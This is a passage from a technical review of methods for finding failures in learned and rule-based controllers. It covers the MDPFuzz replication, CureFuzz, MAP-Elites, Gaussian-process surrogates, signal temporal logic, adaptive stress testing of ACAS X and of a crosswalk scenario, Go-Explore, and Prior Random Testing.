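Mazouni and Gotlieb (2024), in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, first tried to reproduce these results with the original code. They found two serious bugs in the part for Coop Navi, a game in which several agents must cover a set of landmarks without colliding. The pool stored references to the starting states instead of copies, so it filled with final states as each run changed the state, and the program perturbed games that were already over. The code also computed the perturbed copy for the sensitivity check but never ran it, so every sensitivity would have been zero once the first bug was fixed. In the Bipedal Walker code, someone had disabled the lines that ensured a perturbation changed something, and 20 percent of perturbations changed nothing.

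The code also departed from the published method. It capped every ratio in the density formula at 1 and updated the models with only a small part of each run. Its settings for the density model differed from those that Pang and colleagues later confirmed by email. The main comparison depended on a version without the density model, but the code included that version only for Bipedal Walker. That version still computed the densities without using them, which left time for fewer tests within the 12-hour limit. Mazouni and Gotlieb suspect that this unnecessary computation slowed the simpler version on every task in the original comparison.

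After repairing the code, they ran both versions three times on each task. The version without the density model now found more failures on three of the four tasks, but not on CARLA. On those three tasks, it ran as many tests in less than six hours as the full program ran in twelve. When they left the Coop Navi bugs in, they got the original result again, which indicates that the bugs were already there when Pang and colleagues ran their evaluation.

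Mazouni and Gotlieb then reimplemented both versions from the published description and added random testing, which the original study lacked. They also added three tasks to the original four: cart-pole; Lunar Lander, in which a spacecraft must land on a pad; and Taxi, in which a cab picks up and drops off a passenger on a grid. They gave each method 5,000 tests, including the 1,000 used to fill the pool, and repeated each experiment five times, or three for CARLA. Because the limit was on the number of tests, methods that compute slowly were not penalized.

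Even so, the version without the density model found at least as many failures on all seven tasks. It found 175 percent more on ACAS Xu and 33 percent more on CARLA, with little difference on the others. On every task except CARLA, the density model more than doubled the total running time. Both versions beat random testing on six of the seven tasks.

Lunar Lander was the exception, as all three methods did equally well on it. This controller fails in about 0.5 percent of scenarios, the lowest rate of the seven, so 5,000 random tests produce about 25 failures. Mazouni and Gotlieb ran four million evenly spaced tests and found that the failures were concentrated in certain regions, though they had expected them to be scattered evenly over the possible starts. Clustering alone was therefore not enough to give the search an advantage.

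They also varied the three settings of the density model. Changing the threshold from 0.01 to 0.1 or 1 made no substantial difference, because most densities were close to zero or infinity, as long products tend to be. A hundred ratios of 0.9 multiply to 0.00003, and a hundred ratios of 1.1 multiply to almost 14,000, so few densities fall between the thresholds they tried. None of the 20 combinations they tried for the other two settings did best across the tasks.

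Mazouni and Gotlieb recommend the simpler version. Lin and colleagues cite their replication as verifying that the density model is effective but slow, although it supports only the claim that the model is slow. However, the replication counted failures, and Pang and colleagues also wanted the model to find varied ones. The evidence on variety is thin because it consists of two-dimensional plots of data with up to 406 dimensions. In the plots for CARLA and Coop Navi, random testing found a wide range of failures, while those found by both versions of MDPFuzz were concentrated in a few clusters.

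### Spreading tests out

Adaptive random testing keeps new tests away from old ones, while a search that perturbs earlier tests tends to place new ones nearby, even if it also rewards unfamiliar runs. Lin and colleagues measured the spread of 10,000 tests by their entropy, which they computed from each test's distance to its tenth-nearest neighbour. The exponential of the entropy gives an effective volume, roughly the space the tests occupy. On cart-pole, random starts had about 1.7 times the effective volume of the starts that MDPFuzz chose.

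### Predicting tests without running them

A similarity measure can also help to predict how an untested scenario would turn out, which makes it possible to skip tests that look safe. The usual tool is a Gaussian process, a surrogate that estimates a score for any scenario from the scores of the tests already run, along with an uncertainty. Its similarity measure is called a kernel. A common choice is

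$$k(x,x') = \sigma^2\exp\left(-\frac{(x-x')^2}{2\ell^2}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is how much scores typically vary and $\ell$, the length scale, is how far apart two scenarios can be before their scores have little to do with each other. Let $K$ hold the kernel values between all pairs of completed tests, $\mathbf{k}$ the values between those tests and the new scenario, $\mathbf{y}$ the observed scores and $m$ their average. The prediction $\hat{y}$ and its uncertainty $s$ are

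$$\hat{y} = m + \mathbf{k}^{\top}K^{-1}(\mathbf{y}-m), \qquad s^2 = \sigma^2 - \mathbf{k}^{\top}K^{-1}\mathbf{k}.$$

Suppose a tester varies only the cart's starting position. He scores each run by its margin, the 12 degrees allowed minus the pole's largest lean, so a negative margin means the pole fell. A start at position 0 has a margin of 8 degrees, and a start at 0.6 has a margin of 2. He wants to predict the margin at 0.9, the edge of the permitted range, and takes $\sigma$ to be 3 degrees.

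| Length scale $\ell$ | Similarity of 0.9 to 0.6, from 0 to 1 | Predicted margin at 0.9 | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 5.0 degrees | ±3.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.61 | 2.9 degrees | ±2.4 |
| 1.0 | 0.96 | −0.3 degrees | ±0.5 |

The same two tests give three different forecasts. With the shortest length scale, the model treats 0.9 as unrelated to anything tested and predicts the average. With the longest, it extends the downward trend and predicts a failure with some confidence. Programs usually choose the length scale that best fits the scores so far, but the first few tests provide little data for that choice.

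To look for failures, a program can run the scenario with the lowest value of $\hat{y}-2s$, which favours scenarios that look either dangerous or unexplored. Innes and Ramamoorthy (2021), in *Automated Testing with Temporal Logic Specifications for Robotic Controllers using Adaptive Experiment Design*, instead wanted an accurate map of how well a robot performs across all its scenarios. They picked each test where the model was most uncertain or was probably most wrong. To estimate how wrong it was, they left out one completed test at a time and predicted its score from the rest. They then assumed that untested scenarios nearby would have a similar error, which they call a strong assumption.

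In one of their tasks, a simulated arm had one second to reach a cube on a table, and the scenario was the cube's position. The adaptive tests gave a more accurate map than random or evenly spaced ones for most budgets up to 200 tests. With 50 adaptive tests, the map already had roughly the right shape, an arc of reachable positions with a dead zone close to the robot's base. With budgets of 10 to 30 tests, the adaptive method was no better than even spacing, because the model had too little data to guide the choice of tests.

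This task had two dimensions and a score that changed smoothly, which suits a Gaussian process. A Gaussian process's computing time grows with the cube of the number of tests, so it is better suited to a few hundred slow simulations than to 100,000 fast ones.

### Keeping failures that differ

A search that has found one failure can produce hundreds of near-copies of it. Quality-diversity search limits this by sorting runs by what the controller did. *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2024) describes each run by two features chosen by someone who knows the task. For Lunar Lander, these are the spacecraft's horizontal position and vertical speed when it first touches the ground. For Taxi, they are the number of actions before the pickup and the number between pickup and delivery.

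The MAP-Elites version divides the two features into a grid of 50 by 50 cells, each holding at most one scenario. The program begins with 1,000 random tests, then repeatedly perturbs a stored scenario, runs it and finds the cell that matches the resulting behaviour. If the cell is empty, the program stores the new scenario there. Otherwise, it keeps whichever scenario has the lower reward, so copies of the same crash take up only one cell. A second version, novelty search, ignores the reward and favours runs whose features are far from those of earlier runs.

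With 5,000 tests per method and ten repetitions, Mazouni and colleagues counted the distinct failing scenarios that each method found, relative to random testing:

| Method | Bipedal Walker | Lunar Lander | Taxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAP-Elites | 30 percent more | up to 206 percent more | up to 12 percent more |
| Novelty search | 56 percent more | up to 152 percent more | 23 percent fewer |
| MDPFuzz | 17 percent more | about equal | 27 percent fewer |

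On Lunar Lander, MAP-Elites found failures in 189 percent more cells than random testing did. The number of cells with failures did not differ significantly on the other two tasks, so the evidence that MAP-Elites finds more varied failures comes from only one controller.

The Taxi result for MDPFuzz seems to conflict with the replication, in which MDPFuzz beat random testing on the same game. One possible reason is that this study counted only distinct scenarios. Taxi has a limited number of starting positions, so a search that makes small changes can easily return to one it has already tried. The two studies also describe the perturbation for Taxi differently.

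Mazouni and colleagues tested how much the choice of features matters by trying four pairs on Bipedal Walker, combining measurements such as the robot's body angle and the force on its joints. Depending on the pair, MAP-Elites found between 11.5 and 30 percent more failures than random testing, while novelty search found anywhere from about 20 percent fewer to 90 percent more. Novelty search relies on the features alone, whereas MAP-Elites can still use the reward when the features are poor. All four pairs came from earlier research on walking robots, so a tester new to the task could choose a worse pair than any of these.

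### Learning what is unfamiliar

CureFuzz replaces MDPFuzz's density model with a measure of novelty that it learns during the search. It uses two small neural networks. The first has random weights that never change, so it turns every state into an arbitrary but fixed output. The second learns to reproduce that output for the states that come up in the tests. Its error is low for states like those it has trained on and high for others. The novelty of a run is the average squared error over its states:

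$$i = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \phi_{\text{fixed}}(s_t)-\phi_{\text{learned}}(s_t)\rVert^2.$$

He and colleagues call this signal curiosity. The tester doesn't have to choose features or a distance, and the computing cost rises only in proportion to the size of the state. CureFuzz then gives each seed a weight,

$$E = e^{-\alpha r} + e^{\beta i} + \gamma d,$$

where $r$ is the total reward and $d$ is the distance between the final states of the run and of a slightly perturbed copy. Seeds with low reward, unfamiliar states or unstable outcomes get more tests. A hand-made measure remains in the last term, since $d$ is an ordinary straight-line distance. The tester also has to set $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$. Lin and colleagues could not find their values in the paper, and the settings in the published code did not match its formulas.

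He et al. compared CureFuzz with MDPFuzz on two driving controllers, one trained by reinforcement learning and the other by imitating an expert. CureFuzz found more crashes in all five 12-hour runs on each controller. They also counted distinct crashes by dividing each dimension of the scenario into 100 bins and treating crashes in the same cell as one.

| Controller | Crashes, MDPFuzz | Crashes, CureFuzz | Distinct crashes, MDPFuzz | Distinct crashes, CureFuzz |
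|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, reinforcement learning | 120 | 295 | 30 | 89 |
| CARLA, imitation | 86 | 181 | 22 | 60 |
| ACAS Xu | 183 | 268 | 9 | 17 |
| Coop Navi | 52 | 85 | 52 | 85 |
| Bipedal Walker | 126 | 658 | not applicable | not applicable |

These totals don't show how much of the gain comes from curiosity. CureFuzz also changed the rule for choosing seeds, and a 12-hour limit puts MDPFuzz at a disadvantage because its density model takes time to run. The replication found more failures with MDPFuzz by removing that model, so the simpler version would be a fairer baseline.

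The count of distinct crashes also depends on bin width. For the first driving controller, CureFuzz found three times as many distinct crashes as MDPFuzz with 100 bins per dimension, but with five bins, CureFuzz found 10 and MDPFuzz found 9.

### How a similarity measure misleads

The distance between two tests' settings is often a poor measure of how differently the system behaves. Two cart-pole runs may start with the pole's lean differing by a hundredth of a degree and still end with the pole falling in opposite directions, while two runs that start at opposite ends of the track can be mirror images. A search that spreads its starting states evenly will therefore repeat some behaviours and miss others.

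Testers who measure behaviour directly must still choose which part of it to measure. On Lunar Lander, Mazouni and colleagues also compared the final states of failed runs. These were up to 30 percent closer together for quality-diversity search than for random testing, even though quality-diversity search had filled far more cells of the grid. Mazouni and colleagues suggest that the spacecraft touched down in many different places and then slid into the same edge of the landscape. An engineer trying to improve the landing would count these as many failures, but they are a single failure if the concern is that edge.

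Distances also become less informative as the number of dimensions grows. The squared distance between two random points in a $d$-dimensional cube with sides of length 1 has an average of $d/6$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{7d/180}$, so the distance itself typically varies by about $0.59/\sqrt{d}$ of its average. This is 30 percent for the four dimensions of cart-pole, 9 percent for the 47 dimensions of Lin and colleagues' humanoid, and 3 percent for the 406 dimensions of a CARLA scenario. When almost all pairs are about equally far apart, choosing the farthest candidate gains little, and a Gaussian process assigns about the same correlation to nearly every pair of scenarios.

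Grids become uninformative even sooner. The Coop Navi scenario has 12 dimensions, so 100 bins in each give $10^{24}$ cells. For MDPFuzz, He and colleagues report that the tests covered $5 \times 10^{-19}$ of them, or about 500,000 cells. Pang and colleagues' program had run about 531,000 tests on this game in 12 hours. Nearly every test must have landed in its own cell, so the coverage figure is little more than a count of tests. Likewise, the 52 and 85 distinct crashes in the table are simply the total numbers of crashes.

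Lin and colleagues' measure of spread has a similar weakness on the humanoid. With the fifth-nearest neighbour, MDPFuzz scored −40 and random testing scored 14, an enormous difference on a logarithmic scale. With the twentieth-nearest neighbour, the same tests scored 14.7 and 15.2. MDPFuzz produces small groups of near-copies, and in 47 dimensions a few very short distances can dominate the result.

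Local perturbations also become less reliable as the number of dimensions grows. Suppose that after a small change, a failing humanoid start has a 90 percent chance of staying within the failure region in any one dimension. If all 47 dimensions matter and change independently, it stays within the region in all of them only 0.7 percent of the time. A tester can instead change a few numbers at a time, or take smaller steps, though the search will then need more of them to cover the same distance.

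Testers can check a similarity measure against existing runs before relying on it. They take the pairs of scenarios that the measure rates as most alike and compare the two scores within each pair. If these scores agree no better than those of randomly drawn pairs, the measure does not help predict how this controller fails, and testers should try another measure or do without one.

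## Using a score that says how close a run came to failing

Suppose a tester pushes the cart left or right ten times per run, and the pole falls only if all ten pushes go to the right. There are 1,024 possible sequences. If the tester learns only whether the pole fell, every pass looks the same, and he needs 512.5 tests on average even if he never repeats a sequence. If he also records how far the pole leaned to the right at the end of the run, and each extra push to the right increases this lean, he can start from any sequence, reverse one push at a time and keep every change that increases the lean, which makes the pole fall after at most 11 tests.

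The saving depends on the lean increasing all the way to the failure. If the pole falls only under one alternating sequence that builds up a swing, the same search usually gets stuck at ten pushes to the right. Random testing would still find the failure in 1,024 tests on average.

The training reward can't serve as the score on Lin and colleagues' cart-pole task because every passing run gets the same reward. In such cases, the tester has to write a score by hand or derive one from the safety requirement.

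### Distances written by hand

A hand-made score is usually a distance. For cart-pole, Koren and colleagues use the normalized distance from the run's final state to the nearest failure. For a car approaching a pedestrian, they use the distance between them at the end of the run. Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, software that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. They scored each simulated encounter by the smallest straight-line distance between the aircraft.

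These distances can rank runs wrongly. In the aircraft study, a failure is a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically at the same moment. Two aircraft 450 feet apart horizontally and 50 feet apart vertically have therefore failed, and the straight-line distance between them is 453 feet. If one aircraft instead passes 150 feet directly above the other, the run is safe, but a search that minimizes distance would rank it above the failure because 150 feet is less than 453.

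It also matters when the gap is measured. If a car misses a pedestrian by half a metre and then drives on for 20 metres, the gap at the end of the run is 20 metres, which gives the search no sign that the car nearly crashed.

### Deriving the score from a temporal-logic requirement

Signal temporal logic is a notation for requirements on quantities that change over time. A requirement combines simple comparisons, such as "the lean is below 12 degrees", using "and", "or" and "not", along with "always", "eventually" and "until" over a stated period. *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression* (2026) searches for counterexamples to requirements written in this notation, using a robustness value that measures how strongly a run satisfies or violates the requirement.

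The robustness $\rho$ of a comparison is its margin, for example 12 degrees minus the lean. The other operations combine margins:

$$\rho(A \text{ and } B) = \min(\rho_A, \rho_B), \qquad \rho(A \text{ or } B) = \max(\rho_A, \rho_B), \qquad \rho(\text{not } A) = -\rho_A,$$

$$\rho(\text{always } A) = \min_t \rho_A(t), \qquad \rho(\text{eventually } A) = \max_t \rho_A(t).$$

A positive value means that the run satisfies the requirement, and a negative value means that it violates it.

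One example is the cart-pole requirement that the pole always leans less than 12 degrees and the cart always stays within 2.4 units of the centre. The table shows four readings from an imaginary run, with each margin given as a share of its limit.

| Reading | Lean | Position | Lean margin | Position margin | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 degrees | 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
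| 2 | 9 degrees | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 5 degrees | 1.1 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 4 degrees | 1.2 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The robustness is 0.25, the smallest number in the last column, and it comes from the moment when the pole leaned 9 degrees. Without the scaling, the margins at that moment would be 3 degrees and 1.6 units of distance. The smallest margin in the run would then be 1.2, from the cart's position at the last reading, and the near-fall would not affect the score. So the tester still needs to know how to weigh one quantity against another.

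Temporal logic can also express requirements that a plain distance cannot. Suppose that whenever the pole leans more than 6 degrees, it must be back within 3 degrees no more than two readings later. At the second reading, the pole leans 9 degrees, which is 3 over the limit, a margin of −3. Its smallest lean over the next two readings is 4 degrees, which misses the 3-degree target by 1, a margin of −1. Either a small lean or a recovery satisfies the requirement, so the value at this reading is the larger of the two margins, −1. The other readings have positive values, so the run's robustness is −1 degree. The run violates the requirement even though the pole never fell.

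For the two aircraft, the requirement is "always at least 500 feet apart horizontally or at least 100 feet apart vertically". Scaling by these limits gives a score of −0.1 for the near-collision and 0.5 for the safe pass, which ranks them correctly. A score derived this way always agrees with the failure check on which runs failed. However, it depends on a single moment, so a pole that leans 9 degrees once scores the same as one that leans 9 degrees for most of the run.

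Lee and colleagues describe earlier tools, such as S-TaLiRo, that search for failures by minimizing robustness with general-purpose optimizers. These tools look for the most severe violation, so a tester who wants the most likely failure needs a different objective.

### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing turns the search for the most likely failure into a sequence of decisions. At each time step, a program called the solver chooses a disturbance, such as a push on the cart or an error in a sensor reading. The simulator and the controller then advance by one step, and the solver receives a reward. The controller was trained in the same way, except that the solver's goal is to make the controller fail.

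In Lee and colleagues' version, the reward for disturbance $x$ in state $s$ is

$$R(s,x) = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the run ends in failure,}\\ -d & \text{if the run ends without failure,}\\ \log p(x \mid s) & \text{at every earlier step,}\end{cases}$$

where $R_E$ is a large bonus, $d$ is the miss distance and $p(x \mid s)$ is the likelihood of the disturbance. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying likelihoods, so among the runs that end in failure, the likeliest one earns the highest total. The bonus has to be large enough that even a very unlikely failure beats a likely pass. Once the solver has found a failure, its severity no longer matters, and all further effort goes into finding a likelier one.

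The miss distance is optional, and without it the tester replaces $-d$ with a fixed penalty. Lee and colleagues say that a suitable distance can greatly speed up the search, because the solver can then rank passing runs by how close they came to failing.

For ACAS X, they used Monte Carlo tree search as the solver. It stores the disturbances tried so far as a branching tree. At each branch, it weighs the average reward that followed each choice against a bonus for choices it has rarely tried:

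$$Q(s,x) + c\sqrt{\frac{\log N(s)}{N(s,x)}}.$$

Here $Q$ is the estimated total reward, $N(s)$ and $N(s,x)$ count visits to the state and to the choice, and $c$ sets the size of the bonus. When the search reaches the edge of the tree, it finishes the run with random disturbances. The likelihoods for two-aircraft encounters came from a statistical model of pilot behaviour built from radar data covering the whole United States airspace.

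Lee and colleagues searched 100 two-aircraft encounters, using 2,000 runs for each, and found near-collisions in 18. They also searched 100 three-aircraft encounters, using 1,000 runs for each, and found near-collisions in 25. When a search found nothing, they could not tell whether it had missed a failure or whether none was possible from that starting point.

Many of the failures required pilots to fly in ways they rarely do. One likelier kind came from the software itself. The aircraft coordinate in pairs, so when three met, each could receive conflicting messages and then be told to climb at the same rate as the others. One example had a probability density of $5.8 \times 10^{-7}$ under the model, compared with $1.0 \times 10^{-16}$ for an encounter in which one aircraft was boxed in from above and below. The development team already knew about the coordination problem and was working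 on it.

### How the likelihood term can lead away from failures

A mature controller fails only after a series of unlikely disturbances, but the likelihood term rewards likely ones. Suppose that pushes on the cart follow a normal distribution and that the pole falls only if five pushes in a row each exceed one standard deviation to the right. A solver that draws pushes from this distribution will produce five such pushes about once in 10,000 tries. Until it does, every run ends with the same fixed penalty, and runs with smaller pushes receive more reward. If the solver responds by halving the size of its pushes, it will produce the five needed for a failure only about once in 160 million tries.

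A distance term can outweigh this effect. Each push of one standard deviation lowers the log-likelihood by 0.5 compared with no push, so the five pushes lower the score by 2.5 points. In their cart-pole example, Koren and colleagues give the normalized distance a weight of 1,000. A run that ends 1 percent closer to failure then gains 10 points, which more than offsets the loss from the larger pushes. The controller in this example is a neural network, but they give no search results for it.

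### The crosswalk experiment

Koren and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, tested how a search performs without a distance to guide it. They used a scenario from *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), in which a car with noisy sensors approaches a crosswalk at 25 miles per hour while a pedestrian tries to cross. At each step, the solver sets six numbers: the pedestrian's acceleration and the errors in the car's readings of his position and velocity, each in two directions. The solver has access only to the starting conditions and its own earlier choices.

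They compared three solvers: tree search, deep reinforcement learning and Go-Explore. The deep reinforcement learning solver trained a recurrent neural network to output the next disturbance. Go-Explore had set records on Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which a player must complete many steps before earning any reward. Each solver ran for 100 iterations with the same batch size on three versions of the scenario.

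| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance term in the reward | Yes | No | No |
| Pedestrian's start, from the centre of the car's lane | 4 m | 6 m | 6 m |
| Time steps | 50 of 0.1 s | 50 of 0.1 s | 100 of 0.05 s |
| Deep reinforcement learning | Failures found | None | None |
| Tree search | Failures found | Failures found | None |
| Go-Explore | Failures found | Failures found | Failures found |

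In the easy version, all three solvers found failures quickly. Deep reinforcement learning found the most likely failures, and Go-Explore found the least likely. In the medium version, tree search found failures that were more likely than Go-Explore's. The hard version differs only in dividing the same five seconds into twice as many steps, so the longer sequence of decisions must explain why tree search found no failures there.

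The effect of the distance term is much less clear. Between the easy and medium versions, Koren and Kochenderfer switched off the distance term and moved the pedestrian back by two metres. In the easy version, the average disturbance already leads to a collision, so the likelihood term alone guides the solver to a failure, whereas a collision in the medium version requires unlikely disturbances. Deep reinforcement learning might therefore have succeeded in the easy version without the distance term, or failed in the medium version with it. To find out, they would have needed to run the solvers from the same starting position with and without the distance term.

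The paper is also inconsistent about the weight of that term, which is 1,000 in the table of settings but −10,000 in the text. The formula already subtracts the weighted distance, so a negative weight would reward the solver for keeping the pedestrian away from the car. The minus sign is probably a slip, but anyone repeating the experiment still has to guess between 1,000 and 10,000.

The likelihood term is also an approximation. It penalizes each disturbance by its Mahalanobis distance, which for a single push is the number of standard deviations from the expected value. Under a normal distribution, however, the log-likelihood falls with the square of that number. One push of 3 standard deviations and two of zero have a total penalty of 3, while three pushes of 1.1 have a total of 3.3. The solver would choose the first sequence, although it is about 15 times less likely.

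The car's driver was the Intelligent Driver Model, a set of hand-written rules for following traffic and braking, so the experiment doesn't measure how much a distance score helps in testing a learned controller. Lin and colleagues' comparison does use learned controllers. In it, the reward-guided MDPFuzz did worse than random testing on cart-pole, but needed less than a twentieth as many tests as random testing on the underpowered car in the valley.

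### How Go-Explore searches without a distance

Go-Explore keeps a pool of places it has already reached, called cells. It picks a cell, returns to it and tries random disturbances from there. In the original version, a cell is a compressed description of the game's state, and the program restores that state to return. Koren and Kochenderfer wanted a version that works when the simulator's state is hidden. They labelled each cell by the number of the time step and a rounded version of the disturbance applied there:

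$$\text{cell} = \text{hash}(t, \tilde{a}_t).$$

Each cell also stores the full list of disturbances that led to it. To return to a cell, the program resets the simulator and replays the list, which works as long as the same disturbances always produce the same run.

Under this labelling, two runs that apply a similar disturbance at step 20 share a cell even if the pedestrian is in a different place. The program keeps the run with the better score or the shorter path. This loses information but keeps the pool small. If each of the six numbers had five possible rounded values, there would be 15,625 cells per step, or 781,250 for 50 steps. Doubling the number of steps doubles the number of cells but squares the number of possible sequences. That may be why Go-Explore did about as well on the hard version as on the medium one, once Koren and Kochenderfer adjusted for the extra steps.

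The program is more likely to start from cells that have a high estimated value or that it has seldom visited. With the paper's settings, if two cells have equal value, one seen once and never chosen is about 4.3 times as likely to be the next starting point as one seen 100 times and chosen 100 times. This method doesn't require a distance to failure, but the tester must still supply a likelihood model, a failure check and a rule for rounding disturbances. Choosing that rule means judging which disturbances are similar.

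Go-Explore is good at finding failures, but the ones it finds tend to be unlikely. Koren and Kochenderfer added a second stage, called the backwards algorithm, to find more likely ones. It starts with a failing run and trains a neural network from the run's last step, then from the step before, and so on back to the start. This stage improved the results of every solver that had found a failure. In the easy version, where the best possible reward is zero, it brought the rewards of tree search and deep reinforcement learning very close to zero.

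### Steering towards avoidable and varied failures

A score based only on distance to collision is the same for all collisions. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, found that the standard reward often produced crashes in which a pedestrian ran into a car that had already stopped. They tried two changes to the reward, each using more knowledge of driving.

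One change brought in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules for deciding who is to blame for an accident. The rules define a minimum safe distance. For a car at speed $v_1$ behind another road user moving the same way at speed $v_2$, it is

$$d = \max\left(0,\; v_1\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_1+\rho a)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_2^2}{2b_{\max}}\right),$$

where $\rho$ is now the response time, $a$ is the greatest permitted acceleration, $b_{\min}$ is the braking that the rules demand of the car behind, and $b_{\max}$ is the hardest braking possible. Similar formulas cover oncoming and sideways movement. Once the distances in both directions are too short, the car must respond in the prescribed way, usually by braking, and any step in which it doesn't counts as improper.

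Who is at fault depends on the settings. With Corso and colleagues' values, which include a response time of zero, a car at 11.1 metres per second needs 9 metres to stop for a stationary obstacle. With a response time of half a second, it would need about 15.5 metres. An obstacle 12 metres ahead would then be too close, but with a response time of zero the car would have no duty to brake yet.

With the new reward, a crash counted as a failure only if the car had behaved improperly in more than a chosen share of the time steps. The share of improper steps also replaced distance as the guiding score. The printed formula subtracts this share, which would steer the solver towards proper driving, but the reasoning in the text requires adding it.

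They trained one solver with each reward on the crosswalk scenario and drew 1,000 runs from each. With the standard reward, the car was blameless in the most common type of crash. With the new reward, every crash included some improper driving, and in most crashes the improper driving took up more than a quarter of the run. In one example, sensor noise caused the car to drive into a pedestrian without stopping. However, the same rules were used to steer the search and to judge its results, so a high share of blame was to be expected.

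The other change rewarded failures that differed from those already found. To measure the difference, Corso and colleagues divided each path into the same number of segments and averaged the distances between the centres of matching segments. They tested this measure with two cars and two pedestrians, keeping 25 failures from each search.

| Type of failure | Standard reward | With the dissimilarity term |
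|---|---|---|
| Car comes too close to a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
| Pedestrian comes too close to a car | 25 | 15 |
| Cars come too close to each other | 0 | 6 |

Both searches used the same solver and the same number of iterations, so this is a fairer test of one piece of knowledge than the crosswalk comparison. The evidence is limited, because the table covers only one search with each reward and the cars again followed hand-written rules. Corso and colleagues left the combination of the two changes to future work.

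Lee and colleagues screen out hopeless situations in another way, which they call differential adaptive stress testing. They ran ACAS X in one simulator and TCAS, the older system it was meant to replace, in another, and rewarded the solver when ACAS X failed and TCAS did not. The score combined the two miss distances, so it rose when the ACAS X aircraft came close together and the TCAS aircraft stayed apart. Among 27,000 runs from 2,700 encounters, 28 ended in a near-collision with ACAS X only. When they swapped the roles of the two systems, they found 39 with TCAS only.

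If only one of the two systems fails, its failure looks avoidable. The comparison is not exact, though. Both simulators use the same random seeds, but the same seed can produce different pilot behaviour once the systems give different advice.

### Hiding the simulator's state

In *Green Urban Mobility with Autonomous Electric Ferries*, Vatle, Eriksen and Mengshoel measured how much less effective a search is without access to the simulator's state. They tested the collision-avoidance planner of milliAmpere 2, a small passenger ferry that made 400 trial crossings in Trondheim in 2022. The planner is not a learned controller. It follows a fixed route and avoids other vessels only by changing speed, using positions it updates every four seconds.

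The solver steered the other vessels and added noise to the planner's estimates of their positions. In the version that Vatle and colleagues call gray-box, the solver received every vessel's position and heading and chose the disturbances directly. In their black-box version, it chose only random seeds, as in Lee and colleagues' version for simulators with a hidden state. Neither version had access to the planner's internal workings, and both received the distance between the vessels as a guiding score.

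Over 50,000 runs each, the version with access to the state found 4,493 failures (9.0 percent of runs), and the seed version, which lacks that access, found 4,035 (8.1 percent). Vatle and colleagues recommend the seed version because it is easier to use and finds almost as many failures. The difference looks small, but they compared only one search of each kind, and a solver's later runs depend on its earlier ones, so chance could account for much of the gap. They also report no random baseline, so we can't tell how much either search gained from its score.

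That score can rank situations wrongly when there are several vessels, because it averages their distances from the ferry. If one vessel is 10 metres away and another 190, the average is 100 metres. If both are 80 metres away, the average is 80, so the search would treat this safer situation as closer to a collision. Using the smallest distance avoids the problem, and a temporal-logic requirement would produce that score.

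In most of the first failures they found, a vessel rammed the stationary ferry. They changed the failure check to count a collision only if the ferry was moving. This removed the most obvious cases, but some strange ones remained. In one, the ferry was moving at 0.73 metres per second when a westbound vessel turned south and hit it seven seconds later.

A score based on collisions also misses other kinds of failure. Vatle and colleagues point out that if a stationary object blocks the route, the ferry stops and waits, which their search does not count as a failure. A temporal-logic requirement could cover this case, for example by requiring the ferry to eventually come within 5 metres of its destination. A ferry that stops 60 metres short would then have a robustness of −55 metres, even though it never hit anything.

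## Using a guess about where failures lie

A guiding score helps only after some tests have run. Before the first test, a tester can guess from the task which scenarios are hardest, and a good guess can save far more tests than spreading them across the range of scenarios.

### How Prior Random Testing works

Lin and colleagues based Prior Random Testing on such guesses. The tester names a failure-prone value for each dimension, chooses a mapping that links it to the edge of the range, and sets a confidence $\lambda$ of at least 1 to express trust in the guess. The program then places each new test in the largest gap between earlier ones, measuring gaps in a way that favours the edges.

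Suppose a scenario is a single number between 0 and 1, and the program has already tested 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7. The widest gap is between 0.3 and 0.7, but a test at its midpoint, 0.5, would be 0.2 away from the nearest earlier tests, while a test at 1 would be 0.3 away from the nearest one. The program therefore tests 1 first and then 0.5, even though the gap between 0.7 and 1 is narrower.

The new test doesn't land exactly on the edge. The program draws a random number $u$ between 0 and 1 and tests

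$$x = 1 - 0.3\,u^{\lambda}.$$

With $\lambda = 1$, the test is equally likely to land anywhere between 0.7 and 1. Lin and colleagues set $\lambda = 20$, which puts 89 percent of such tests within 0.03 of the edge.

If the tester expects failures in the middle of the range, the mapping swaps the middle and the edges. It replaces a value $t$ up to 0.5 with $0.5 - t$ and a larger one with $1.5 - t$. This preserves the spacing within each half of the range, but 0 and 1 both become 0.5. In two dimensions, all four corners map to the same scenario, so several of the program's early tests are nearly identical.

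Finding the emptiest point in many dimensions takes too much computing, so the program chooses one number at a time. It starts with the dimension that has the largest gap relative to its range. After setting that number, it keeps only the earlier tests with the closest values in that dimension and looks for the largest gap in the remaining dimensions. After 10,000 cart-pole tests, it keeps about a tenth at each step, which leaves 1,000 tests, then 100, then 10. For a humanoid with 47 numbers, it keeps about 82 percent at each step, so setting any one number does little to narrow down which earlier tests are close.

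Lin and colleagues also list guesses for tasks they did not test, such as more vehicles on the road in CARLA, larger obstacles in Bipedal Walker and longer distances in Taxi. To use these guesses, a tester has to express the scenario as numbers with fixed ranges, and the program discards invalid combinations.

### The comparison on four controllers

Lin and colleagues tested one controller for each of four tasks. Besides cart-pole, they used Lunar Lander, where a scenario is the initial push on the spacecraft in two directions, and Mountain Car, where an underpowered car must climb out of a valley within 200 steps. They also used a simulated humanoid that must walk for 1,000 steps without falling, after 47 small changes to its starting pose and speeds. They guessed that failures lie at the edge of every range for all tasks except Mountain Car, where they guessed the middle.

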